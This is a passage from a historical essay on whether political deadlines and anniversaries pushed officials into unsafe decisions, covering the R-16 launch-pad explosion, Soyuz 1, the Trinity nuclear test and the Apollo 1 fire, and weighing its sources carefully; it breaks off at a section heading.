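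Yoon prefers a death toll of 122, with 74 immediate deaths and 48 later ones. That is hard to believe, because almost everyone on the list of injured would have had to die. Still, 92 may be too low. RussianSpaceWeb also reports that 84 soldiers and officers lie in the mass grave at the range, ten more than the number of military dead in its own total. When Oberg visited in 1990, he counted 54 names on the memorial there, and his guide thought that about 40 other bodies had been sent home for burial.

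Secrecy made accounts of the explosion harder to check. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to say the same. The figure of 300 deaths comes from reports that reached the West during those years, including one from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA.

### Explanations that do not need the anniversary

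Nedelin's rank explains the crowd around the missile better than the deadline does. He himself broke the rule against staying near it, and no officer on the range had the authority to send him away. The lack of a procedure for draining the missile largely explains why the crew repaired it while it was fuelled, since draining it would have meant improvising with toxic, corrosive liquids.

Military rivalry could explain the haste. The first Soviet article on the disaster, published in the magazine Ogonyok in 1989, blamed the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* likewise attributes the pressure to the need to show that the Soviet Union had working intercontinental missiles. Yangel's side also wanted to outdo a domestic rival, the liquid-oxygen R-9 that Korolev was developing.

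The programme's later record supports this view. The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, when no major Soviet holiday was near, and five months before the July date that Chertok gave for the *first* launch. By the end of June the team had launched nine missiles, and only two had flown more or less as planned. The project was evidently still in a hurry, but its management had changed. Sokolov, the general whom Nedelin had reportedly called a coward, was now chairman of the state commission. He made individuals responsible for each technical problem and had the crew document every operation in the assembly building. One missile fell 500 metres from a launch pad that June, but RussianSpaceWeb's log of the flights lists no casualties. The new rules may not be the only reason, since people had also just seen what the missile could do.

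Documents from the time confirm the outline of the disaster. They include a message sent to the Kremlin that night over Yangel's signature, the casualty list and the inquiry's report. Some independent American evidence also supports it. In 1965 the CIA concluded, probably from intercepted communications, that the Soviet Union had made a prolonged, unsuccessful attempt to launch a missile on 23 and 24 October 1960, and it had a separate indication of an explosion near the Aral Sea.

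The evidence about motives is much weaker. Accounts of the July 1961 target, the proposal to drain the tanks, Nedelin's replies, the calls from Moscow and the resetting of the distributor all come from memoirs or later witness statements. Khrushchev's son Sergei described the resetting in his memoirs, quoting a witness who had overheard one person in the bunker ask whether to move the switch to zero and another tell him to go ahead.

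The best argument for blaming the anniversary concerns Yangel's decision to send the missile to the range in September, rather than the events of October. Many technical problems were still unsolved, and the control system had gone through only limited testing before engineers installed it. A few more months of testing might have revealed the fault that started the engine. The government decrees on the R-16 from May 1958 and May 1959 may give a planned date for the first flight. If that date was July 1961, Nedelin cut months from the programme, and the holiday is a likely reason. If it was the autumn of 1960, he was keeping to the plan.

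## Soyuz 1 and the Soviet anniversaries of 1967

Vladimir Komarov became the first person to die on a spaceflight when the parachutes of his Soyuz 1 capsule failed on 24 April 1967. May Day was a week away, and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution was in November. In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the historian Asif Siddiqi reconstructed the flight from diaries, memoirs and tapes of the radio traffic, which Slava Gerovitch transcribed in a Moscow archive. These sources are better than those for the R-16, and they show clearly that officials skipped a test they had good reason to run. It is much less clear that they did so because of an anniversary, although popular accounts often say that the Kremlin sent Komarov up in a ship known to be unsafe in order to have a triumph for the occasion.

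### Three failed tests

By early 1967 no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for almost two years. NASA had flown ten Gemini missions in that time, and its astronauts had practised the rendezvous, docking and spacewalks that a Moon landing would need. The Soviet Union planned to respond with Soyuz, a new spacecraft that was years behind schedule. Sergei Korolev, who had led the crewed programme from the start, had died in 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin had taken over the design bureau.

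The first crewed mission was meant to catch up in one go. Komarov would take off alone in Soyuz 1, and three cosmonauts would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The ships would dock, which no Soviet spacecraft had yet done, and two of the three would spacewalk to Komarov's ship and return with him. The hatch was only 66 centimetres wide, barely enough for someone in a spacesuit. *Challenge to Apollo*, an earlier book by Siddiqi published by NASA, recounts that Mishin opposed widening it on the first few ships because the work would delay them by months. In August 1966 officials instead moved the life-support packs from the cosmonauts' backs to their waists. The programme was already giving up margins to save time more than a year before the revolution's anniversary.

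All three uncrewed tests failed:

- In November 1966 the first ship lost the propellant it needed to point itself and could not hold steady while braking. An explosion destroyed it before re-entry.
- On 14 December the second rocket shut down on the pad. About 27 minutes later the escape system, which was still active, fired its own engine and set the rocket alight. The explosion wrecked the pad, and a major who had sheltered nearby died.
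- On 7 February 1967 the third ship reached orbit but could not turn its solar panels to the Sun. It came down on the frozen Aral Sea and sank. A badly fitted plug in the heat shield had led to a hole in the base of the capsule, 30 millimetres by 10. Soyuz crews were to return without spacesuits, so the loss of air would have killed them.

After the December explosion, managers added an uncrewed flight and postponed the crewed mission from January or February to March. They did not add another uncrewed flight after the hole in February.

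### The decision to carry a crew

Two of Mishin's deputies, Konstantin Bushuev and Yakov Tregub, spent February and March asking the people responsible for each system whether it was ready to carry a crew. Most recommended a crewed flight. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that engineers had not tested the improved heat shield enough. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* dates the crucial meeting to about 14 February, a week after the third ship took off, and describes Prudnikov as apparently the lone dissenter.

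The majority had an argument that did not depend on any date. Mishin and several other members of the state commission believed that a cosmonaut could have brought the November ship home. Most members thought that a crew could also have dealt with the faults that appeared in orbit in February, because the systems that failed had manual backups. According to his diary, Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of cosmonaut training, was even pleased that the troubles showed the need for a pilot. The argument did not apply to the hole, which a pilot could not have survived. To address that problem, the commission relied on a new one-piece heat shield.

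The cosmonauts were not obviously reluctant either. Mishin's notes from 17 January record Komarov pressing for an early move to crewed flights, though this was before the February test. Boris Chertok, another of Mishin's deputies, heard similar impatience from Komarov's backup, Yuri Gagarin.

On 25 March Kamanin told the Military-Industrial Commission, which managed the defence industry, that he had full confidence in the flight. He was relying on Mishin's word that the base of the ship was now sound. On 14 April, according to The Space Review, technical heads told the state commission about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, including faults in the telemetry, communications and orientation systems. The commission decided to start fuelling anyway. Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary who oversaw the space programme, sounded anxious when Mishin telephoned him later that day.

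Kamanin wrote in his diary on 15 April that he was not fully confident the whole flight programme would succeed, but that there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch". He wondered whether he simply missed Korolev's optimism. His doubts are valuable evidence because they contradict what he had told his superiors three weeks earlier. But they concerned a complicated mission, and he gave no sign of expecting Komarov to die.

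### The failures in orbit

Soyuz 1 lifted off at 3:35 a.m. Moscow time on 23 April. Its left solar panel stayed folded against the hull, and the sensor used to locate the Sun and stars had fogged up. The ship needed 23 to 25 amperes and was getting 12 to 14 at best. Thruster exhaust interfered with another set of sensors, which used ions in the upper atmosphere to measure the ship's orientation.

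The day before, the chief designers had told the crews that they would cancel or postpone Soyuz 2 if the rendezvous system failed or the panels on Soyuz 1 gave too little charge. They kept to this rule, giving up the docking and a plan for the spacewalkers to free the jammed panel by hand. The Soyuz 2 cosmonauts complained of "excessive caution and indecisiveness". The managers had accepted a high risk before launch, but they were still prepared to give up a spectacular mission once a condition agreed in advance had been met.

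Komarov tried to return on the 17th orbit, but the ship flew through a region with too few ions for its sensors, and the control system blocked the braking engine. A manual attempt on the same orbit also failed. Two orbits later he lined the ship up with the horizon by eye, let the gyroscopes hold it through the Earth's shadow, corrected its alignment by hand and fired the engine for 146 seconds. No cosmonaut had trained for this. On the tapes that The Space Review quotes, he is calm through the last contact, when he tells the ground that everything is in order.

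### The parachute and the missing test

A small braking parachute opened as planned but could not pull the main one out of its container. Sensors detected that the capsule was falling too fast and released the backup parachute, which tangled under the still-attached braking parachute. Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground.

The official investigators thought that air pressure had jammed the main parachute. Once the parachute's container opened, it held thin air from high altitude, while the cabin around it was still at sea-level pressure. The difference squeezed the container's walls inwards until they gripped the tightly packed parachute. The three test flights could not have revealed this, because one ship blew up before re-entry, one never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. The Space Review reports that engineers had also dropped the parachute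 system at least four times without trouble, and that the investigators put this down to chance.

Chertok later published another explanation. The factory baked each capsule to harden its heat-protective coating, and he believed that workers had baked the Soyuz 1 capsule with the parachute containers in place but without their proper covers. The coating material could then have left the inside of the containers rough and sticky. RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* notes that the drop tests would have missed this because the test capsules had ordinary foam in place of the real coating and never went into the oven. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the ship's leading developers, doubted this theory because the production records did not support it. Mishin believed for many years that someone had packed the parachute badly.

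Siddiqi names three people who objected to the launch at various stages: Prudnikov, General Aleksandr Mrykin of a leading research institute, and General Anatoly Kirillov, a deputy chief of the launch site. None of them thought the parachute might fail, so the jam was an unrecognised hazard. However, everyone involved knew that no Soyuz had yet flown in space and landed intact, so launching without another uncrewed flight was an accepted hazard.

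One more uncrewed test might not have found the parachute fault. If the official explanation is right, the drop tests reproduced the same pressures, and the parachute jammed one time in five, then four clean drops would happen about 41 per cent of the time, and an uncrewed capsule would probably have landed safely too. Siddiqi thought Soyuz 2 would have failed in the same way under either explanation, but if the jam was partly a matter of chance, its crew might have survived. If the drop tests failed to reproduce the pressures, or if Chertok was right and the uncrewed test had used a capsule from the same batch, that test would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

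The test ship would also have had to survive long enough to open its parachute. Komarov brought Soyuz 1 back manually after its automatic systems failed. Without him, the same ship might have stayed in orbit or burned up, in which case engineers would have learned about the solar panel but not the parachute.

A rule requiring one completely successful uncrewed flight before any crewed one would have protected Komarov better than a single extra test. Siddiqi calls this a basic rule of the early space race, but he also reports that Korolev broke it in 1965 by launching Voskhod 2, the first spacewalk mission, without a fully successful test flight before it. Mishin's team may have been following that example.

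### The claimed dates

The link to the revolution's fiftieth anniversary is the best documented. TIME's *Death of a Cosmonaut* reported within days of the crash that Moscow had been hinting for months at space spectaculars to celebrate the anniversary. At a press conference on 22 April, Komarov dedicated his flight to it. SlavX's *Death of a Spaceman*, an essay on the cosmonauts' legends, also finds signs in Kamanin's diary of political pressure to fly by the anniversary.

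The fiftieth anniversary alone did not require a crewed flight in April, because it fell on 7 November, 28 weeks after the launch. Eleven weeks had passed between the February test and Komarov's flight. At that pace, an uncrewed ship could have flown in late April and a crewed one in July, with almost four months to spare. The year's schedule was crowded, however, since officials also hoped to send cosmonauts around the Moon before the end of the year.

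May Day explains the timing better, although the evidence for it is weaker. Siddiqi says there is "reason to believe" that officials timed the flight to roughly coincide with the holiday, and notes that an uncrewed test would hardly have marked the occasion. He cites no order or minute that sets the date. On 14 April the commission allowed eight days for preparation and settled on a launch on 24 or 25 April. That looks like an engineering schedule, though officials may already have had the holiday in mind.

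Another claimed deadline was a summit of communist leaders in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia. RussianSpaceWeb reports that at least one Russian source says Ustinov pressed Mishin to fly on the eve of the summit. Brezhnev was there when Ustinov telephoned him with news of the crash, so the timing fits very well, but there is little other evidence that Ustinov applied this pressure. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* repeats the claim in almost the same words, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

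Of the anniversaries, Lenin's birthday on 22 April has the weakest case as a reason for the Soyuz 1 flight. The launch came a day after it, but neither Siddiqi nor RussianSpaceWeb gives the birthday as a reason. The commission had tentatively scheduled the launch for two or three days after the birthday, which it is unlikely to have done if officials had been aiming for that date.

In March, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet Union was not tied to a particular date and would fly only when sure of success, and he blamed American haste for the recent deaths of three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire. A Soviet general could hardly have said otherwise in public, but the crewed flight had already slipped from winter to March and then to April, which gives his claim some support.

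### Siddiqi's judgement and Mishin's denial

Siddiqi lists three broad causes: the anniversaries, the pressure to end the two-year gap in crewed flights, and a management system that discouraged dissent, which he thinks was perhaps the most important. He says the American lead ultimately motivated the decision itself.

In a 1990 interview, Mishin said that his bureau had never worked in peace, and that ignorant officials believed they were doing their duty by shouting "Let's go, let's go!" But when the interviewer asked whether his deputies might have made mistakes, he replied that deadlines and pressure had "nothing to do with that", because no one in charge of a system would have approved the flight without being certain that the system worked.

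Mishin had an obvious interest in saying this, as his bureau had built the ship and recommended the flight. It is also hard to believe that everyone was certain, with 101 anomalies on the list and a known dispute over the heat shield. But he accepted that there was pressure and denied only that it had caused technical errors. If officials were always shouting, the bureau would have been in a hurry in any month, which weakens the case for blaming a particular holiday.

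Siddiqi's earlier book explains how such pressure could work without an order. The participants denied that Brezhnev or Ustinov had explicitly told them to fly as soon as possible. But leading designers may have feared for their jobs, so a complaint from either man about the lack of Soviet successes was enough to make them hurry. In the worked model, such pressure would raise the penalty for each week of delay, whether or not there was a deadline. Missing May Day might have added a final penalty, but there is too little evidence to say how large it was.

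Siddiqi's point about dissent also needs qualifying, because the objectors were heard and the majority outvoted them. Some of that majority may have kept quiet about their doubts, as Kamanin did in March, but others seem to have sincerely believed that a pilot could handle the remaining faults.

### The story of the 203 faults

In the best-known version of the story, nobody in the programme could have sincerely believed that Soyuz 1 was safe. *Starman*, a 1998 biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, claims that cosmonauts and engineers, Gagarin among them, listed 203 faults in the ship, but that everyone was too afraid of Brezhnev to submit the list. Komarov supposedly knew that he would die and flew anyway, because Gagarin would otherwise have taken his place. If this were true, Soyuz 1 would be one of the clearest cases of a hazard accepted for political reasons.

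SlavX's essay traces the most dramatic details to Venyamin Russayev, a KGB officer, and no second witness corroborates them. Other parts of the book conflict with the evidence. Komarov does not scream or curse on the tapes, and nobody could have heard him after he lost contact, because the capsule's main antennas were in the lines of parachutes that never opened properly. Bizony replied that an official Soviet transcript "isn't worth the paper it's written on", which is a fair warning about Soviet documents, but Gerovitch worked from the recordings themselves. Komarov's supposed sacrifice is also doubtful, because officials would hardly have chosen Gagarin, a national hero, as the backup if they had been certain the ship would kill its pilot.

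A similar story was circulating well before *Starman*. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer at Mishin's bureau who emigrated in the 1970s, wrote in 1982 that the bureau's managers knew the ship needed more work but the Communist Party ordered the launch anyway. He listed the parachutes among the systems that had shown faults. If he was right, the parachute danger was at least partly recognised. But he referred to four preliminary launches when there had been three, and he repeated a rumour, which Siddiqi thinks unlikely, that Mishin had opposed the flight.

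At a meeting on 14 April, technical heads described at least 101 anomalies to the commission that was about to approve the launch. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody dared to report the faults. The story may still be based on a real list, since engineers routinely recorded defects.

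## The Trinity nuclear test and the Potsdam conference

At 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the desert of southern New Mexico. President Truman was in Germany, about to negotiate with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and wanted to know whether the United States had a working atomic bomb. The project's meteorologist had preferred a later date, and the test spread radioactive dust over ranches and small settlements. The evidence is better than for the Soviet cases because the physicist who directed the test wrote an official account soon afterwards. Historians would have studied Trinity whatever its outcome, so the case is less likely to suffer from selection on the outcome.

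### How the test came to fall on 16 July

The bomb used high explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a runaway chain reaction began. Most senior people at Los Alamos thought this design too new to use in war without a test. The uranium bomb later dropped on Hiroshima was simpler, and they saw no need to test it in full.

The first target date for the test was 4 July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, replaced it on 14 June with a window from 13 to 23 July, as Maag and Rorer recount in *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* (1982). On 30 June the organisers made 16 July the earliest date, although the forecast was better for the 18th and 19th. Maag and Rorer attribute this decision to Truman's need for the result at Potsdam.

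According to *Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976), the declassified version of the test director's own report, the date of the test depended on when the scientists would be ready as well as on politics. For most of June the working date was 13 July. At the meeting on 30 June, each division leader gave the earliest date by which his work could be finished, and the committee postponed the test by three days, to 16 July, to include some important experiments. The explosives division needed until then too. So 16 July was the earliest day the team expected to be able to fire the bomb. Bainbridge also wrote that people had made commitments in Washington to fire as soon after 15 July as possible. These political commitments explain why the team did not wait any longer once the bomb was ready.

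The organisers had good reason to wait for better weather. Jack Hubbard, the meteorologist, had asked each group what weather it needed and compared the answers with his long-range forecasts. His first choice was 18–19 or 20–21 July and his second was 12–14 July, according to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*. He listed the 16th only as a possibility. The organisers had moved the test to accommodate experiments and explosives, but they did not move it again for the weather.

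At the start of July, the project's leaders still seemed willing to let the weather delay the test. The schedule set it for the 16th "if weather permits", and on 5 July Oppenheimer warned two colleagues by telegram that the weather might delay it by several days. By mid-July this had changed. General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, ordered the test for the 16th, and Carr (2021) writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history written at Los Alamos, that Groves would not postpone it whatever happened.

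The schedule left little time to fix other problems. Many of the explosive blocks had air gaps inside, and there were too few good ones for both the bomb and a trial implosion without plutonium on 14 July. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, spent most of a night opening the gaps with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive. He did it himself because he didn't want to ask anyone else to. With more time, the laboratory could presumably have cast better blocks.

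### A conference timed for the bomb

Truman put off the start of the Potsdam conference until mid-July in the hope that the bomb would have been tested successfully by then, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Potsdam* (2016). If the scientists had kept to the planned test date of 4 July, he would have had the result almost two weeks before the talks opened on 17 July. Delays at Los Alamos used up all of that margin. By then three governments had arranged to meet, and the timing of the test was much easier to control than that of the conference.

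It is less clear who turned this hope into an order. A New Mexico history textbook from CNM, a community college in Albuquerque, claims that Truman insisted on 16 July. Bainbridge's report mentions only the commitments in Washington, without naming who made them. Hubbard privately complained about the date the military had assigned, according to his Nuclear Museum profile.

The war with Japan was also a reason to hurry. Los Alamos staff were working through the night well before the final week, and they wanted the plutonium bomb because they could build more of them quickly. In the worked model, the war made every week of delay more harmful, while Potsdam added a penalty for missing one particular day. The war alone would probably have brought the test to mid-July. It explains less well why the test could not wait two more days for better weather, since the United States did not drop a plutonium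 bomb on Japan until 9 August.

### The night of 15–16 July

A nuclear explosion close to the ground sucks up soil, which becomes coated with radioactive material and later falls back as fallout. In dry weather the wind can spread this dust thinly over a wide area, but rain can wash a lot of it out of the cloud at once, and anyone living below may receive a dangerous dose. The test site was attractive partly because it rarely rained there.

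Groves and Oppenheimer had planned the explosion for 4 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep and few would see the flash. On the evening of the 15th, a thunderstorm began. Carr describes three options. If the team fired on time in the storm, they could heavily contaminate the surrounding area. If they postponed the test to another day, Truman would start the talks without knowing whether he had a bomb. If they waited a few hours for the storm to pass, more people would be awake to see the explosion.

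They chose to wait. At about 2 a.m. the weather started to improve, and they moved the test to 5:30. The rain stopped at four. At about 4:45 Hubbard forecast that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal", with calm air at the surface, light and variable winds higher up, and a clearing sky. The test plan gave the final decision to Oppenheimer, Hubbard, Bainbridge and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, and one vote against would have stopped the test. None objected, and they gave final approval at 5:10.

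The veto may have been hard to use under pressure from Groves, who reportedly told Hubbard that he would hang him if the weather did not cooperate. But Hubbard would have been punished for a forecast that was too optimistic, so the threat also gave him some reason to be cautious.

Carr concludes that the leaders sacrificed security for safety and for the demands of international politics. The sacrifice was fairly small, because many of the people who saw or felt the explosion across a wide region would have noticed it at four o'clock too. Newspapers carried the army's prepared story about an ammunition dump. The later hour also made the cloud easier to track, because the crews no longer needed searchlights. The diplomatic deadline fixed the day but not the hour, and the team chose an hour that avoided the worst danger.

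They still gave up part of their safety margin. The June medical plan assumed dry air, so that the explosion could not set off a thunderstorm, and a steady wind of at least 30 miles an hour to carry the cloud past the nearest towns. On the morning of the test, the humidity was above 80 per cent between 12,000 and 18,000 feet, and there was no such wind.

### What the planners knew about fallout

Fallout was an accepted hazard. Weeks before the test, the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. According to the National Security Archive (2024), they thought someone in the area could receive about 22 roentgens (R, the unit of radiation exposure then in use) within hours. But about three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose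 even on the most extreme assumptions.

Groves worried more about publicity. When James Nolan, a laboratory doctor, brought him a safety plan, Groves asked whether Nolan was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, later persuaded Groves to approve the plan.

On 10 July Oppenheimer accepted a recommendation to evacuate people if their total dose was likely to reach 60 to 100 R. Four days later, Warren and two other doctors set the upper limit at 75 R over two weeks. They also raised the evacuation threshold to 15 R an hour. The safety standard at the time was 0.1 R a day, or 1.4 R over two weeks, so they were prepared to let local residents receive more than fifty times as much. The limits covered only radiation from outside the body and ignored dust that people might breathe in or swallow.

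Secrecy explains these limits better than Potsdam does, because an evacuation would have attracted attention on any date. The army did prepare for one, stationing 144 men with 140 vehicles near Bingham, a hamlet north-east of the site, with supplies to keep 450 people for two days. Officials planned to say that gas shells had exploded in the ammunition dump if they had to move anyone.

### The doses that people received

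The cloud split into three parts, and the highest drifted north-east at about 14 miles an hour. At 8:30 a.m. Magee measured 20 R an hour in a canyon about 20 miles from the explosion, which was above the evacuation level. Joseph Hoffman, the only person authorised to order an evacuation, measured 15 R an hour east of Bingham at 9:05. He did not order one, because he believed nobody lived in the most contaminated places, and at about 1 p.m. he sent the evacuation detachment away.

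The next day, two of the doctors found the Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, living about a mile from the canyon. The planners had missed them when mapping the area's residents. The doctors decided not to move the family. Louis Hempelmann, in charge of health at Los Alamos, later estimated that the Ratliffs had received 47 R in the first two weeks, which was within the project's limit but more than thirty times the normal standard. Rain on the evening of the test had probably washed more radioactive material into their drinking water. The planners knew about fallout in general but had not recognised the hazard to this family.

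The Ratliffs seemed healthy when doctors visited. Their dogs developed raw, bleeding paws, and the army bought 75 injured cattle from local ranchers. Hempelmann said many years later that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but that neither they nor the laboratory could prove it.

Later researchers have had the same difficulty. In 2010 a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation levels in some public areas had been 10,000 times higher than current rules allow. It drew no conclusion about harm, because nobody had worked out how much radioactive material people took in from air, water and food. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute tried to fill this gap. They estimated that the fallout might account for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all their cancers,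 with more than 70 per cent of the extra cases in five counties. They warned that the uncertainty was too great for any firm estimate.

### What waiting until 18–21 July would have changed

A short delay to the test would probably have done Truman little harm at Potsdam. On 16 July he received only a brief coded message that the test had gone well. According to *Countdown to Hiroshima* (Mitchell, 2023), Groves's full report reached Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, on 21 July. Truman did not mention the weapon to Stalin until 24 July, and the Allies issued their ultimatum to Japan on 26 July, so even a test on 21 July would have come before both. However, Truman would have spent the first days of the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. More bad weather might have extended the delay, and nobody in New Mexico could know on 15 July when he would need the result.

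The benefit to people living nearby is much less certain. Hubbard's preferred dates suited photographers and aircraft as well as the doctors, and his long-range forecast could have been wrong. The wind the planners wanted in June might also have made things worse. Warren, who had seen the readings, wrote privately to Nolan on 22 July that if they had fired "in a steady wind as planned", there would have been "high mortality", and he called the result a narrow escape.

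Wind speed affects how radioactive fallout is when it reaches a town. The planners assumed that its radioactivity is inversely proportional to the time since the explosion. A cloud moving at 14 miles an hour reaches a town 28 miles away after two hours. At 30 miles an hour it arrives in just under one hour, when the same dust is roughly twice as radioactive. But a faster wind also carries the dust further before it lands, which spreads it out, so the total dose could be higher or lower. Warren seems to have been alarmed by a *steady* wind, which would have kept more of the cloud together over one strip of land.

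On 15 July the organisers believed that better weather was a few days away, but they accepted the extra risk of going ahead in poorer conditions, mainly because of Potsdam. In hindsight, keeping to that date quite possibly did not increase anyone's radiation dose, and it may even have reduced some doses.

Most of the fallout would have occurred whatever day the test was held. The amount of radioactive material depended mainly on the size of the explosion, officially estimated at about 21,000 tons of TNT, compared with the planners' best guess of 4,000. Much of it came down nearby because the bomb was on a tower only 100 feet high, so the fireball touched the ground and took in hundreds of tons of earth. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,750 feet and produced much less local fallout. The Los Alamos team chose the tower largely so they could photograph and measure the blast well.

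The test's planners had also chosen the site in September 1944, long before the Potsdam conference was arranged. The alternatives included San Nicolas Island, off the coast of California, but the New Mexico site required less travel from Los Alamos. After seeing where the dust had landed, Warren advised Groves to hold any future test at least 150 miles from the nearest people.

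## Kennedy's lunar deadline and the safety of Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon "before this decade is out". NASA had more than eight and a half years, far longer than anyone had for the R-16 or the Trinity test. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, and critics asked whether the deadline had made the agency careless. NASA still landed a crew in July 1969, five months early. The deadline probably contributed to the fire only indirectly. It more clearly influenced two risky decisions that succeeded: testing all the stages of the Saturn V rocket together, and sending Apollo 8 to the Moon in December 1968.

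### How NASA got a later date

Seamans, then NASA's general manager, writes in his memoir *Project Apollo* (2005) that a NASA working group had concluded in February 1961 that a Moon landing was possible between 1968 and 1971. On 14 April, two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, Congressman David King told Seamans at a hearing that the Russians had spoken of landing in 1967, for the fiftieth anniversary of their revolution, and asked whether NASA would try to match that. Seamans replied that NASA was aiming for 1969 or 1970, but 1967 might be possible with far more money.

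A draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967. James Webb, the head of NASA, telephoned the president's speechwriter to ask for a less bold commitment, and they settled on the end of the decade. The change added two or three years of slack to the schedule.

In 1962, NASA was planning a first lunar landing in late 1967, the historian John Logsdon recounts in his essay *Project Apollo*. When Kennedy asked about landing in 1966, NASA administrator James Webb answered that this would take a "crash, high-risk effort". Webb offered to try if the president thought it in the national interest and provided the money, but Kennedy left the plan as it was.

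Kennedy cared more about beating the Soviet Union to the Moon than about meeting the deadline. In November 1962 he told Webb that finishing six months behind the Soviet Union would be very serious if it happened because NASA had not given the landing enough priority. If the Soviet Union had dropped out, a landing in 1970 would have done him much less harm. After his assassination the programme became partly a memorial to him, which made the date harder to change.

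The pledge also included "returning him safely to earth". Landing a crew on the Moon on time would not have fulfilled it if they died there, and because NASA launched its astronauts in public, it could not have hidden their deaths. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Kennedy had made part of the safety work visible to the people who wanted the deadline met. But the public could see only whether the astronauts came back, not how much safety margin they had or how carefully NASA ran its ground tests.

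### The fire in Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in their sealed Apollo capsule at Cape Kennedy, rehearsing the countdown for a flight due on 21 February. The rocket below them had no fuel. At 6:31 p.m. one of them reported a fire. The fire burst the cabin about 15 seconds later and had used up all the oxygen within half a minute. The men died from breathing toxic gases.

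The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (Senate Report 956, 1968) describes how dangerous the test was. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure, which gave it over five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure from the fire held it shut. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to remove it. The first firemen took nearly nine minutes to arrive because no responsible official had classed the test as hazardous.

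The committee's main explanation was complacency. NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its earlier Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fire in a spacecraft. Its engineers also believed that they had removed every source of ignition from the capsule. Partly for this reason, they gave it no fire extinguisher and no quick-opening hatch, which they also feared might open by accident in space. The committee could not otherwise explain why hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger.

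Some of the most dangerous choices had little to do with the lunar deadline. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* traces the use of pure oxygen on the ground to 1960, a year before Kennedy's pledge. After a test pilot passed out in a Mercury cabin filled with air because nitrogen had leaked into his oxygen supply, engineers decided to fill the cabin with oxygen instead. North American Aviation, which built the Apollo capsule, later pressed for a mixture of gases. NASA refused because the equipment would be heavier and more complicated, and because astronauts breathing nitrogen could get the bends if the cabin lost pressure. A simpler system was presumably also quicker to build, but NASA's reasons would have applied without a deadline.

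### What NASA knew about fire

The fire hazard was better recognised than the committee's account suggests. In 1963 NASA warned in its own contingency plan for Apollo that even human skin could burst into flame in pure oxygen. In October 1966 Hilliard Paige, a vice president of General Electric, which advised NASA on safety, wrote to Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo spacecraft. Paige warned him not to rely on the record of Mercury and Gemini, and said that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal.

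Shea passed the letter to a deputy, who took seven weeks to answer because of what he called "our usual press of more significant problems". The deputy reported that the danger was low. Shea then reassured Paige, but added by hand that if a fire did start, "we do have problems". Shea had also ordered staff the previous August to clear flammable material out of the capsule, but they did not, and technicians later added more Velcro and some nylon netting. NASA had scheduled an inspection of the cabin for 29 January, two days after the fire.

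Shea accepted the general hazard of a cabin fire because he thought a fire very unlikely. He and his colleagues had mostly imagined one in flight, when the oxygen would be at only 5 psi, and they had tested the cabin's materials at that pressure. After the accident, investigators found that the materials burned at least twice as fast at 16.7 psi, the pressure used in the ground test. The particular danger of that test seems to have gone largely unrecognised.

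Webb, the head of NASA, provided the best direct evidence that the schedule mattered. He told the Senate committee in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example of the changes, but it is not entirely clear whether he meant that NASA had known how to do this earlier or had learned it from the fire. He was also explaining to senators why the redesign was taking so long, but he still admitted that the schedule had kept some known improvements out of the spacecraft.

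The improvements that would have helped most on 27 January would have taken much less time. NASA could have removed the netting and arranged for firemen to stand by in a day or so. The flight was still more than three weeks away, and a short delay would not have threatened a landing in 1969. The lunar deadline is therefore a poor explanation for why nobody took these precautions.

The deadline may have mattered more by keeping everyone busy. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* (Benson and Faherty, 1978), a chapter of a NASA history, reports that the capsule reached Florida in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished. The test teams then had to handle 623 changes, and they worked round the clock, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. People with that much to do are likely to put off a danger that has not yet caused trouble, and the seven-week delay in answering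 Paige fits this explanation.

The same history also contains evidence against this claim, because managers let the schedule slip and completed the tests when equipment failed. The backup crew was due to test the capsule in a low-pressure chamber on 15 October. They successfully completed the test on 30 December, after technicians had twice replaced the unit that controlled the cabin's atmosphere.

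### The Phillips review

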